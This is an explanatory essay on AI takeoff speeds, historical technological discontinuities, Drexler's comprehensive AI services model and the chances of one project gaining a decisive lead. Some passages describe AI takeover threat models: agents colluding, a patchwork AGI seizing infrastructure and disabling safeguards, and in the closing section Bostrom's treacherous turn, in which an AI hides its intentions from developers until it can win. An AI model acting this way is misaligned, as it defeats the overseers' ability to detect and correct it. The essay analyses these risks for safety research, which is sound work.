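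Christiano wants developers to make that period longer. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thinks AI companies should stop working on better algorithms right now. He told Patel that they should not resume until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone would need to run a copy. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and the company that built it could no longer risk slowing down, even if it saw its AI going out of control. A fast takeoff was supposed to give a project time to be careful, but if security is as poor as Christiano believes, the project could lose its lead to theft when it most needed that time.

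## What past technologies show about sudden jumps

AI Impacts had been collecting examples of sudden leaps in technology since 2015. On 23 February 2018, the day before Christiano published his essay, the group posted *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. The group wrote that large jumps are extremely rare in technology as a whole, and that it knew of no compelling reason to expect one in AI. It called the question open because many people who had thought about it disagreed.

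They also explained that the answer mattered because a party might gain a decisive strategic advantage if AI made a large jump on the way to AGI, and arguably could not gain one otherwise. If so, planning for a single dominant project is important only to the extent that a jump is likely. But smooth growth can also produce a huge lead if it is fast enough, so evidence that jumps are rare makes only one of the two routes to a decisive lead less likely.

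### Arguments that AGI is an exception

AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments for expecting a jump from AGI in particular. It answered one of them, the comparison between chimpanzees and humans, much as Christiano did. Three others are more relevant to whether a single project could pull ahead.

AI Impacts called one argument for a sudden jump "deployment scaling". Building the first AGI may take years of research, but its developer could run a huge number of copies soon afterwards, so the world's total intelligence might rise abruptly. AI Impacts replied that almost every product is expensive to develop but cheap to copy. Millions of computers can run a new, better audio player, but most of them already have one that is only slightly worse. Cheap copying can therefore make an existing jump larger, but it is hard to see how it could start one. This is a good answer as long as slightly worse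 AI is already in wide use, as it is in 2026.

Another argument for a sudden jump is that intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm, which somebody might find in a single step. A discovery that valuable could bring an enormous jump. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things and jumps are still rare, so anyone who thinks intelligence is different needs a strong reason. The strength of this reply depends on the quality of the historical sample. AI Impacts also considered whether deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was already the right algorithm and needed only more hardware and some adjustment. In that case people would ordinarily expect gradual progress, and the growth of language models since 2018 has looked more like this than like a single discovery.

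The feedback argument, which Yudkowsky had used against Hanson, is that AI will speed up its own improvement. AI Impacts answered that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else. It accepted that growth could speed up quickly enough to look much like a jump, even if each step was only a little faster than the last, and that a quantitative model predicting very fast growth could make the argument strong. Its reply to this argument is the least satisfying of the three, because a count of sudden jumps doesn't show how far smooth growth can accelerate.

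### Measuring a jump in years

"Sudden" needs a scale that works for bridges as well as for bombs. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the one the group used, which is the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same improvement:

size of jump = (new value − last value) / past progress per year − years since the last value

Suppose the record was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. At the old rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years, but it took five, so the jump is 95 years. If the trend is exponential, the same calculation works with the logarithms of the values.

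The researchers called a jump of 10 to 100 years *moderate* and one of at least 100 years *large*. They called a jump *robust* if, in their judgement, it clearly broke with an established trend. Many apparent jumps were not robust because the earlier data were too sparse or erratic to establish a clear trend. The researchers excluded cases where a quantity rises from zero, since every new invention raises the number of such inventions from zero.

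Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic example. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from roughly half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. In 1945, nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

On an exponential trend, a fourfold gain in 1,000 years is one doubling every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 multiplies the figure by 2,250, which is about 11.1 doublings:

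11.1 × 500 years ≈ 5,600 years

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact dates and values, and puts the jump at about 7,000 years of earlier progress. A straight line through the round numbers rises by only 1.5 units in a thousand years, so the jump would equal about three million years of progress on that trend. The jump is huge by every method, but its size in years depends heavily on the curve used.

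Writers on AI risk often mention nuclear weapons, but as Grace (2015) pointed out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, they usually compare AI to the start of a chain reaction, as in Yudkowsky's example of the Chicago pile. The leap in explosive power was a different event, and it seems to have come from the vast gap between the energy of chemical reactions and that of nuclear ones.

The leap also nearly disappears when measured by explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimated that TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, in 2014 dollars. The same explosive power from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 with a share of the development costs. The comparison is crude, since it sets the price of a chemical filling against that of a whole bomb, but it gives no sign that the first nuclear weapons were cheaper than TNT for the same power. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons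 cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for improvements in them and there are many small ones to find.

The 2018 page has a related argument about guns. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets reached 500 metres a second, manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. If they succeeded, bullet speed might jump while value for money hardly changed. Like Christiano's argument about investors, this assumes that people can foresee the benefit. With nuclear weapons they mostly couldn't, since even physicists generally thought such weapons impossible a few years before 1945.

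### The results in 2020

AI Impacts published its main results in April 2020. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the number of trends studied as 37 at the start and 38 in the summary, and the project's table has 38. The researchers found ten events that had caused a large robust jump in at least one trend. The sizes below come from the project's main page, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, revised in 2020).

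| Year | Event | What jumped | Years of past progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| c. 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
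| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
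| 1987 | The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Another five events caused moderate robust jumps, and 48 more caused jumps that were not robust. Thirty-two per cent of the trends had at least one large robust jump. On average, a trend had one such jump every thousand years, and these jumps accounted for 14 per cent of its total progress.

Several of the jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour. If it could have crossed an ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of ocean liners. The speed and range of aircraft improved over the following years, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919. The first to do so was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so the speed record for the crossing jumped.

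This is close to Yudkowsky's argument that smooth gains in technology need not produce smooth effects. Grace noted that anyone watching the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump from ballistic missiles, because a missile has to travel extremely fast to cover that distance. Forecasting a similar jump in AI is difficult because it is hard to know which ability corresponds to a missile's range.

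The two AI trends in the study had no substantial jump. The rating of the best chess program rose smoothly enough between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-labelling contest in 2012 and persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, was only a few years ahead of its trend. The chess result is solid, but the AlexNet result is less certain because AI Impacts had only two years of earlier contest results for comparison. Still, AlexNet shows that an invention can change the direction of a field without a large jump on the obvious measure.

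Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any material was known to superconduct rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 afterwards. Grace warned that this pattern was a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, anyone who sees a jump should expect further rapid progress, and a rival who continues at the old pace will not catch up.

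Grace's overall conclusion was less reassuring than the 2018 page. Jumps, including large ones, were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". She had taken the difficulty of finding good cases as a sign that few existed, but the researchers then came across many where they had not particularly been looking.

### How far the numbers carry over to AI

The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions, some through a bounty for discontinuous technologies, and pursued those that looked promising and had usable data. Because this selection was not random, the figure of 32 per cent is, at best, an upper limit on how often an ordinary trend contains a large robust jump. Poor data, however, lower the figure, since a real jump cannot count as robust without a clear trend before it.

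Large jumps were also more common in some kinds of measure than in others. AI Impacts distinguished features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures of how well the product does its main job, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. Among 16 trends in product features, it found 32 large jumps, including some that were not robust. Among six trends in performance, it found none. Across the whole sample, 39 per cent of trends had a large jump. If the six performance trends had been as prone to jumps, the chance of finding none would be about 5 per cent. This is weak evidence, because there were only six such trends and the researchers sorted the trends after the fact, but it supports Christiano's view that usefulness improves smoothly when people are trying to improve it.

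The choice of curve matters most when growth is speeding up. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Measured against an exponential trend, that is a jump of around 400 years. But British warships, which the researchers used as a stand-in for ships in general, had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a definite date. Measured against the hyperbola, the jump is only 11 or 13 years. The jump could hardly have been larger, whatever the ship's size, because the curve reached infinity about that many years later. But no one actually built a bigger ship for some forty years.

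The choice of trend line matters for AI because several models of an intelligence explosion predict hyperbolic growth. A researcher who fitted an exponential to the early years of such growth would record a jump later on, while one who fitted a hyperbola to the same data would record none, so they would disagree about whether progress had been continuous.

The annual rate is also hard to apply. At 0.001 a year, a given trend has about a 3 per cent chance of a large robust jump over 30 years. But if large jumps supply 14 per cent of all progress, the chance depends on how much progress remains, not on how many years it takes. A field that makes several centuries' worth of ordinary progress in a decade might then have a far higher chance of a jump than the 1 per cent that the annual rate implies.

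Later in 2020, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the problem of selection in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been looking for jumps. After some quick reading on each, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24 per cent of the list. He guessed that closer study would confirm a third of those as large and robust, which gave 4 in 50, or roughly 10 per cent. For AI he raised this to 30 per cent, which he said was based on his experience as a forecaster and not on any principled method.

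One commenter compared Sempere's sample with that of AI Impacts, which had investigated eight of the same technologies. Sempere considered seven of the eight plausible cases of a big jump, and AI Impacts had confirmed jumps in three, all large and robust. Three in seven is slightly more than the third Sempere had assumed, and would raise his estimate from 8 per cent to about 10. The commenter added that some of Sempere's entries, such as robotics, were whole fields. A broad field can easily have a jump somewhere in it while most of its technologies improve steadily.

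Another commenter thought the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress was almost useless for AI risk, because a historian with enough archival work and hindsight can find a smooth trend behind nearly anything, including the Industrial Revolution. The commenter suggested asking instead whether the effects were sudden for other large groups, and questioned whether progress in large ships had been continuous from the Aztecs' perspective. Sempere replied that he had not been looking for smooth trends. Radar improved through many versions during the Second World War, but he still counted it as a jump because it improved so fast, and German submarines became much less effective once their enemies had it.

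The objection is a good one. A base rate can help someone who follows the right measure closely, as AI researchers do with benchmarks, but it is of little use to a government that first notices a technology when a rival uses it.

### Jumps and lasting power

The case for a decisive project depends largely on how much a jump helps the people who make it. Most of the ten events helped them very little. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years before its owners sold it. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. The Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city, and Germany lost the war. The builders of the pyramids kept their height record for almost four thousand years, but it gave them no control over what others built.

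Nuclear weapons are the only serious candidate for a sudden jump among past technologies. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano (2018) accepted that the case for a jump was far stronger for them than for any other technology. He guessed that a four-year lead would have given a decisive strategic advantage but that a two-year lead would not.

The United States had a lead of just over four years, from its first nuclear test in July 1945 to the Soviet one in August 1949. One reply to Christiano was that the United States could not have used this lead to dominate the Soviet Union. As late as 1948 it had fewer than 100 bombs, and the new jet fighters could shoot down the slow aircraft that carried them. Others thought the advantage was real but the Americans chose not to press it. Either way, even the largest jump in the modern part of the sample did not produce a singleton.

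This evidence suggests that a jump is far from sufficient for lasting dominance. The 2018 page proposed that a jump is necessary, which this evidence can't test. A test would have to start from cases of dominance and check whether jumps came before them.

The nuclear case is less comforting when applied to AI, because a developer can copy software almost at once. One commenter pointed out that the United States invented the bomb in 1945 but could not mass-produce it until after 1950. AI Impacts had argued that copying cannot create a jump but can amplify one, so if a jump in AI did happen, rivals would not have the delay that gave the Soviet Union time.

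### Jumps in AI since 2020

Sempere thought that GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI released in 2020, might have been a discontinuity, which was part of his reason for raising the estimate for AI. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the relationship between a model's size and its performance was already known and OpenAI had spent more money to build a larger model, so any jump was in spending. Another replied that several of the historical jumps had also come from sudden spending, such as the roughly $23 billion (in 2018 dollars) spent on the Manhattan Project.

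The first commenter then considered a secret American project that had spent a trillion dollars on AI, when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. At the rate at which AI developers were then increasing their use of computing power, this 10,000-fold lead came to slightly less than four years of progress, which AI Impacts would not have counted as even a moderate jump. The commenter offered this as a reason to think jumps in AI are unlikely, but it also shows a weakness of measuring jumps in years of progress, because in a field that moves this fast, a project could have a 10,000-fold lead and still look unremarkable.

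Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), cites the historical base rate in support of "approximate continuity", the assumption that general ability rises fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. The researchers also searched for tasks on which a model had gone from guessing to more than 90 per cent correct in one step, and found only a few. Two examples were GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a task chosen because it misled language models. Both jumps followed a roughly tenfold increase in computing power.

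Google DeepMind assumed that AI ability would improve smoothly as inputs such as research effort grew, but not necessarily smoothly over time. If AI takes over AI research, research effort could grow so fast that ability rises sharply within a short time without breaking this assumption. Google DeepMind considered this a serious possibility. Its version of continuity is thus compatible with the feedback loop that AI Impacts had thought unlikely to dominate.

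Individual skills can appear suddenly. Some researchers had attributed these jumps to crude scoring that gives an answer no credit unless every part is right. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) presents evidence that some of the jumps are real. A given model either learns a concept or doesn't, partly by chance, and the probability of learning it rises smoothly as models get larger. A developer might therefore get an important skill early through luck, but a rival training a model of similar size would have a similar chance.

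The clearest recent case of a jump in general ability is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tried several curves on four measures of progress and found that three had sped up. Two straight lines fit those three best, with a one-off jump when reasoning models appeared and progress two to three times as fast afterwards. Grace had noticed the same pairing of a jump with a new growth rate in older technologies. The three measures lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, and other abilities may not have sped up as much.

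OpenAI's o1-mini was a small jump by historical standards. Before its release, the best models had been gaining about 6 points a year on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. The model scored 136.6, compared with 130.0 for the best earlier model, released twelve weeks before. That gain equals 1.1 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' formula subtracts the quarter of a year that had passed, which leaves a jump of about ten months. The threshold for a moderate jump is ten years. Since o1-mini's release, the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year.

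Epoch AI estimated in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend in cybersecurity, mainly in exploiting known software flaws. The 90 per cent confidence interval ran from 3 to 13 months.

These figures depend on the scale as well as the curve. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has nothing like the Celsius scale, on which one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. Without such a scale, nobody can say how big a leap a new model is, only how far it departed from the trend on a particular index. Measuring jumps in years of past progress partly solves this problem, because it compares a model with its predecessors and needs no absolute unit. But stretching one end of the scale would still bend the trend and change the size of the jump.

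The order in which companies reached each score does not depend on how the scale is spaced, and it is more relevant to whether one project could gain a decisive lead. In January 2025, four months after o1-mini came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that scored higher than it on Epoch AI's index. At the end of March, Google DeepMind took first place from OpenAI, which won it back about two weeks later. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses a similar combined scale, also puts several leading developers close together. OpenAI's discovery sped up the whole field, and its rivals adopted the method before the company could turn a ten-month jump into a lasting lead.

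## Drexler's picture of advanced AI as many services

People who argued about takeoff speed usually pictured AGI as a single agent, a system that plans and acts to achieve its own goals. Eric Drexler doubted that general intelligence required such an agent. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that it could come instead from a growing collection of AI systems, each doing particular tasks for somebody. He called this model *comprehensive AI services*, or CAIS. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where Bostrom also worked, published the work in January 2019. Drexler had been circulating parts of it online since December 2016, so some researchers had already been discussing the ideas for two years.

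### Automating research one task at a time

Drexler expected AI to speed up its own development, perhaps enough to bring an intelligence explosion, but he disagreed with Bostrom and Yudkowsky about how this would happen. AI research consists of human tasks, so if people can eventually automate any human task, they can also automate AI research. Researchers design chips, write benchmarks, devise training methods and search for better network designs. They can automate these tasks one by one, and each automated task speeds up the whole process. By 2017 they were already using machine learning to find better network designs and training algorithms, though people still had to decide which possibilities the search should cover.

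None of these tasks requires a system that can do everything or rewrite itself. A better program for designing chips leads to faster chips, which help researchers train better networks, and those can improve the chip-design program. The technology can improve this way without any single machine improving itself. The process can produce agents, but it can continue without them. Drexler thought that putting a whole research operation into one agent would be harder than leaving it spread across many services, and would make it no more useful.

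Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how piecemeal automation could still end in very fast progress. If AI does a share *f* of the research work in almost no time, and people do the rest at their usual pace, research speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f*)

Automating half of research work doubles its speed, automating 90 per cent makes it 10 times as fast, and automating 99 per cent makes it 100 times as fast. This calculation ignores the time that experiments take, and people may find new work as old work disappears. Still, it helps explain how Drexler could think a technological discontinuity unnecessary and still warn that AI might advance surprisingly quickly.

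### Translation as a bounded service

In a 2019 summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defined a service as an AI system with a bounded task, meaning one with limits on what it has to produce, what resources it can use and how long it can take. Drexler's main example was a translation system, which takes in a text, produces another text, and is then finished. To translate superbly, it might need to know a great deal about history, psychology, chemistry and engineering, because people write about all of these. But if developers train it for both quality and efficiency, it will use that knowledge only to translate.

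Bostrom had argued that agents with a wide range of final goals would have reasons to protect themselves and acquire resources. Drexler answered that this applies to goals that extend indefinitely into the future. A system whose only task is to translate a page using few resources would only waste effort by trying to acquire a data centre.

The collection becomes general because one of its services develops new services. If somebody has a task that no existing system can do, the development service can train a new system or combine several old ones. The services together could eventually do any task, even if each can do only a few.

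Drexler also separated learning from competence. AI developers usually train a system, release a fixed version, collect data from many copies of it, and then train a better one. They can test the fixed version before they release it, and it won't change while people use it. People learn while they work, which is why it is natural to imagine a superintelligence that keeps changing as it acts.

Drexler meant the model partly as a description of how people already developed AI and partly as advice to continue. He hoped developers would accept the advice because they could follow it without losing speed or performance. His critics mostly disputed this assumption.

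### Superpowers and supercapabilities

Drexler's objection to the idea of a decisive strategic advantage begins with Bostrom's definition of a "cognitive superpower". Under this definition, an agent has a superpower in some area only if its ability there substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. The six superpowers Bostrom listed were intelligence amplification, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology development and economic production.

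Drexler used the word "supercapabilities" for abilities that are enormous by present standards. A superintelligent system would have supercapabilities, but it would have superpowers only if nobody else had anything comparable. For example, an AI that finds software flaws a thousand times faster than any person has a supercapability, but defenders with a similar AI can find and fix many of the same flaws first. Supporting premise 2 of the case for a decisive project therefore requires evidence about the gap between the leader and everyone else, not just an estimate of the leader's own ability.

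Drexler also doubted that any one system would ever hold most of the world's AI capability, because many groups were doing AI research with many different techniques. Any successful design would also be software, so people could run many copies, train them on different data and give them different jobs, including looking for faults in what other systems proposed. He thought it would be easy to stop such systems from colluding if they differed enough in what they knew and what they were supposed to do.

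This is a good argument against a single dominant system but a weaker one against a single dominant company, since a company can run a million varied copies of its best AI without giving anyone else access.

### The leader that the model still allows

Drexler himself expected automation to increase the advantages of private tools and large corporate resources. He wrote that if progress accelerated steeply and the fastest groups kept their tools to themselves, wide gaps could open between competitors and leave one leader with most of the strong capabilities.

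Amdahl's law shows how this could happen. Suppose that one company has automated 95 per cent of its research and another has automated 99 per cent. The first works 20 times as fast as it would without AI, and the second 100 times as fast. If the two were equally fast before, the extra four percentage points make the second company five times as fast as the first. It can pull ahead just by having better tools than its rival, without an agent that has goals of its own.

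CAIS thus removes the ruling agent from the case for a decisive project, but a company or government with a large collection of obedient services could still gain a decisive strategic advantage, and its leaders would decide how to use it. Drexler wrote that his work made the problem of what AI systems might choose to do look relatively tractable, and drew attention to what people might choose to do with them. He saw possible benefits in both concentrating and dividing AI capability. Concentrated capability might be easier to control, while organisations that each held a different part of it would have to depend on one another and could keep each other open to inspection.

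Drexler was sceptical about the usual plan for a winning project, in which a powerful AI takes control of the world and shapes the future according to human values. He thought it impossible to define human values in a way that people would generally accept, or to build a system that they would trust with that job. He also thought it would be difficult to take control, openly or secretly, without provoking powerful states to strike first.

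The first two difficulties don't apply to every version of the case. MIRI had proposed an AI with only the abilities needed to end the immediate danger, which wouldn't require anyone to define human values. The third is harder to avoid, because a government that learns of a project intended to shut down everyone else's AI has a strong reason to stop it, however limited the project's own AI is.

### Defending the world in advance

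Drexler thought that somebody might well build a dangerous superintelligent agent, but that a well-prepared world could contain it. Superintelligent services would design attacks and defences and test them against each other in simulations that made the attackers unrealistically strong. Once the designers knew how to block every attack by a wide margin, people would build the defences on a far larger scale than seemed necessary, before any hostile agent existed. They would then monitor the physical capabilities of potentially untrustworthy actors and intervene if any became threatening. Because the system would have to guarantee only physical security, nobody would need to align a general agent first.

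A security service run by one body that watched the whole world and could stop anyone would be much like a singleton, at least in matters of security. Drexler called for the service to be impartial but left open what laws would govern it and how powerful states would come to agree on it.

In the comments under Shah's summary, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, questioned whether there would be the period of "unopposed preparation" that Drexler's plan relied on. He argued that once powerful services existed, someone could connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, give them internet access, and have something close to an AGI agent. Many people would want to do this if it gave them a chance to take over the world before the defences were ready.

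Shah suspected that Drexler would say such an agent couldn't take over, because it would be hardly more capable than the services around it. Dai replied that Drexler would then have had no need to discuss special defences against agents at such length. Shah gave a different reason to expect a delay. He said existing training methods produced systems that optimised over limited periods, so long-range planning might be especially hard to build. But he accepted that the arguments weren't so strong that everybody should believe Drexler.

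Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, thought Drexler would want senior decision-makers to restrict access to the services best at strategic planning. This assumes that fairly responsible organisations will have comprehensive services well before anyone else has equally powerful AI. McCluskey found the assumption plausible but called it one of the weakest parts of the analysis. It is also very close to premise 1 of the old case. Drexler didn't want the leading organisations to create an agent that rules the world, but his defence still works best if they are careful and far ahead.

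### Whether agents would win anyway

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discussed the model with Drexler several times before publishing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agreed that services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he thought very powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, while weaker ones would be hard to combine into anything that could compete with a unified agent.

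Ngo doubted that people could divide every difficult task among separate services. His example was the essay he was writing, which required him to keep in mind a general impression of Drexler's ideas, built up from conversations and reading, and revise it as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could hold that impression while another wrote the essay. People also use the same mental abilities for most of what they do, so it might be cheaper to build one system with those abilities than many systems with overlapping ones.

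Shah drew a similar conclusion from the recent history of AI. In computer vision and language processing, researchers had got better results by training one network on a whole task than by connecting parts that people designed, and robotics seemed to be moving in the same direction. He expected services to come first because they need less computing power, but he expected general agents to outperform them later.

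Drexler replied to Shah by email that general agents seem simpler and more efficient only because people ignore the mechanisms inside them. The point is fair, since a system that both translates and designs chips must contain whatever those tasks require. But if training can produce that machinery, developers don't have to design it all themselves, so a general system could be very complicated inside and still be easier to build than separate services.

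After this exchange, Shah separated two questions that the debate had often combined. He still disagreed with Drexler about whether advanced systems will consist of distinct parts that people can understand. But he thought Drexler might be right that these systems will not pursue long-term goals, even if they are tightly integrated, because developers would still train them for bounded tasks.

Others, including Scott Alexander in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), expected economic pressure to produce agents even if services worked well. Alexander imagined an AI that studies how people have made paperclips, proposes plans to a human manager and raises efficiency by 10 per cent. An agent that found radically new strategies and carried them out itself would do much better, so the manager would eventually want one. He also wondered whether intelligence and agency could stay separate. People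 choose what to look at, which books to read and whose advice to seek, and an AI that made such choices for itself might outperform one that didn't.

Alexander's review is a less reliable guide to Drexler's views on AI research. Alexander wrote that automating every part of that research would be an odd project and nobody's first choice, but Drexler regarded such automation as the natural result of trends that had already begun.

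Drexler answered the economic argument by distinguishing tactical decisions from strategic ones. He agreed that people would hand control to AI in markets and battles, where a fast reaction can decide the outcome. But strategic decisions allow more time, and an AI that could make an excellent decision could also suggest excellent options to a person. He expected senior leaders to make the final choice themselves, if only because they would want to keep their authority.

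Ngo doubted that this would last. A company has little reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on one AI's advice or on the way another AI carries it out. The company might then connect its AI services into one system and tell that system to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than the other proposed threats.

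Drexler's answer is more convincing about presidents and the heads of large companies than about everyone else. A trader who wants to earn the most money for the least work has no authority to protect, and would welcome an agent that needed no supervision.

### The model and the AI of 2026

In late 2026, a few companies train the most capable AI models and sell access to them as services. Their customers increasingly run the models as agents, alone or in teams. Drexler described how people would develop and use AI more accurately than he described the systems themselves. Companies still release fixed versions and train the next ones separately, and they have automated their own research piece by piece. But he expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas a single general model can translate, write programs, answer medical questions and make plans.

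In 2019, a commenter on Shah's summary described a language model that many services would share, including translation and typing correction. Each service would report its mistakes to the model, which would improve it for all of them. Shah mainly worried that the shared model would become harder for people to interpret. Developers have since adapted general language models to many uses, though they have mostly trained the general model first.

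Drexler reviewed his predictions in 2023 and thought his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although the technology had developed very differently from anything he had expected. He pointed out that developers could give a general model a narrow role, so general ability didn't have to mean general goals. But he conceded that language models had significantly weakened his argument that a single general system would be too complex, and that general agents seemed easier to build than he had thought. He thought people would probably build such agents, though he still knew of no persuasive reason to prefer them.

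The success of general models also weakens Drexler's argument that capability would stay spread out. He relied partly on the variety of AI techniques, with different systems for vision, speech and translation. Now that one model can do all three, a company with the best model leads in many fields at once. Drexler also predicted that access to large computing resources would be critical, and that need helps explain why so few companies compete at the top.

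AI companies now expect general agents to do much of their research. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI that people might soon build an AI system that could develop its own successor. Drexler's distinction still partly holds, since a model that trains the next model doesn't have to rewrite itself. But in Clark's scenario, one system could do the work that Drexler had divided among many, and an agent would drive progress as well as result from it.

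This also makes his warning about private tools more pressing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecast in February that the effective workforce of each leading American lab would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, and that nearly all of it would be AI. If every lab grows at a similar pace, none gains much on the others, but if one lab has agents that are substantially better at research and doesn't sell them, its lead could widen in the way Drexler described.

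In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) return to the idea of general intelligence spread across many systems, and credit Drexler with an earlier version of it. They argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that have complementary skills but are not individually general. In their example, an agent that can't write a financial report alone asks a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, then combines the results. They expect cost to encourage such arrangements, because the best general model is too expensive for most tasks.

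They wrote in December 2025, when most models could complete only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. Models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a single agent depends less on others for skills it lacks. The argument from cost still holds, and companies can still get more done by running many agents at once.

A patchwork AGI could also arrive suddenly, even if every agent in it had improved slowly. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that introducing a better system for assigning tasks could make a network of existing agents much more capable. People might not notice at first, because developers usually test agents one at a time. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes governing agents by monitoring each one and the interactions between pairs. It acknowledges that this could miss a group of agents that was gradually turning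 into something more powerful.

In a January 2025 essay in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, Drexler continued to argue that people can use AI to make AI safe without having to trust it. His original proposal depended on systems that were different enough to check one another. Today, the agents in a team may all be copies of one model, which could make them cooperate more easily but also gives them the same blind spots. Tomašev and colleagues are more worried about collusion than Drexler was, and cite evidence that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without communicating.

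Their own proposal is to make agents trade in controlled markets. Each agent would have an identity linked to a legal owner and sometimes have to put down a deposit, which it would lose if it behaved maliciously or negligently. Automatic controls would slow or stop trading if activity became dangerous. Regulators would also try to keep any agent, group of agents or owner from acquiring too much power and computing capacity, because a dominant group could outcompete everyone else and then resist correction.

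Somebody would have to run these controls, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this creates a new danger. Powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, could take over the central infrastructure and then disable the safeguards or use them as weapons.

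## How far researchers' views moved between 2018 and 2021

By early 2019, Christiano, AI Impacts and Drexler had all given researchers reasons to doubt that one AI project would suddenly leave the others behind. It is harder to tell how many researchers they persuaded, because most of the evidence comes from a few essays, talks and interviews, and one survey.

### Conclusions that relied on a jump

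Tom Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, compared the older arguments with the newer ones. He wrote it in February, while working on AI governance at the Future of Humanity Institute, and published it in May. In his account, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* combined the alignment problem with a sudden jump in AI capability to conclude that an existential catastrophe was likely. The assumption of a jump supported three steps in that argument.

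One argument based on a sudden jump in AI capabilities was that an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage. An AI can dominate the world only if it is far stronger than every other AI, and a jump would give it that lead. Adamczewski considered the assumption of a jump crucial to this argument, which is slightly too strong, since fast but smooth growth can also produce a huge lead.

The jump also explained why developers could not solve alignment by trial and error, since the first serious failure might come from a system nobody could correct.

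Finally, the jump made a *treacherous turn* more likely. This is Bostrom's term for an AI behaving well while it is weak, because its developers would otherwise change it or shut it down, and then turning against them once it is strong enough to win. Good behaviour in tests would then be no evidence of good intentions. If AI improves gradually, some weaker systems should lie clumsily or rebel too early, and people will catch them, but a jump could skip that stage.

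This last argument assumes that a weak AI would try to deceive people. But an AI that can hide only 95 per cent of what it is doing, to use Yudkowsky's example, will wait if it can judge its own chances. Gradual progress therefore gives a warning only if AI systems become willing to deceive people before they become good at judging whether they will get away with it.

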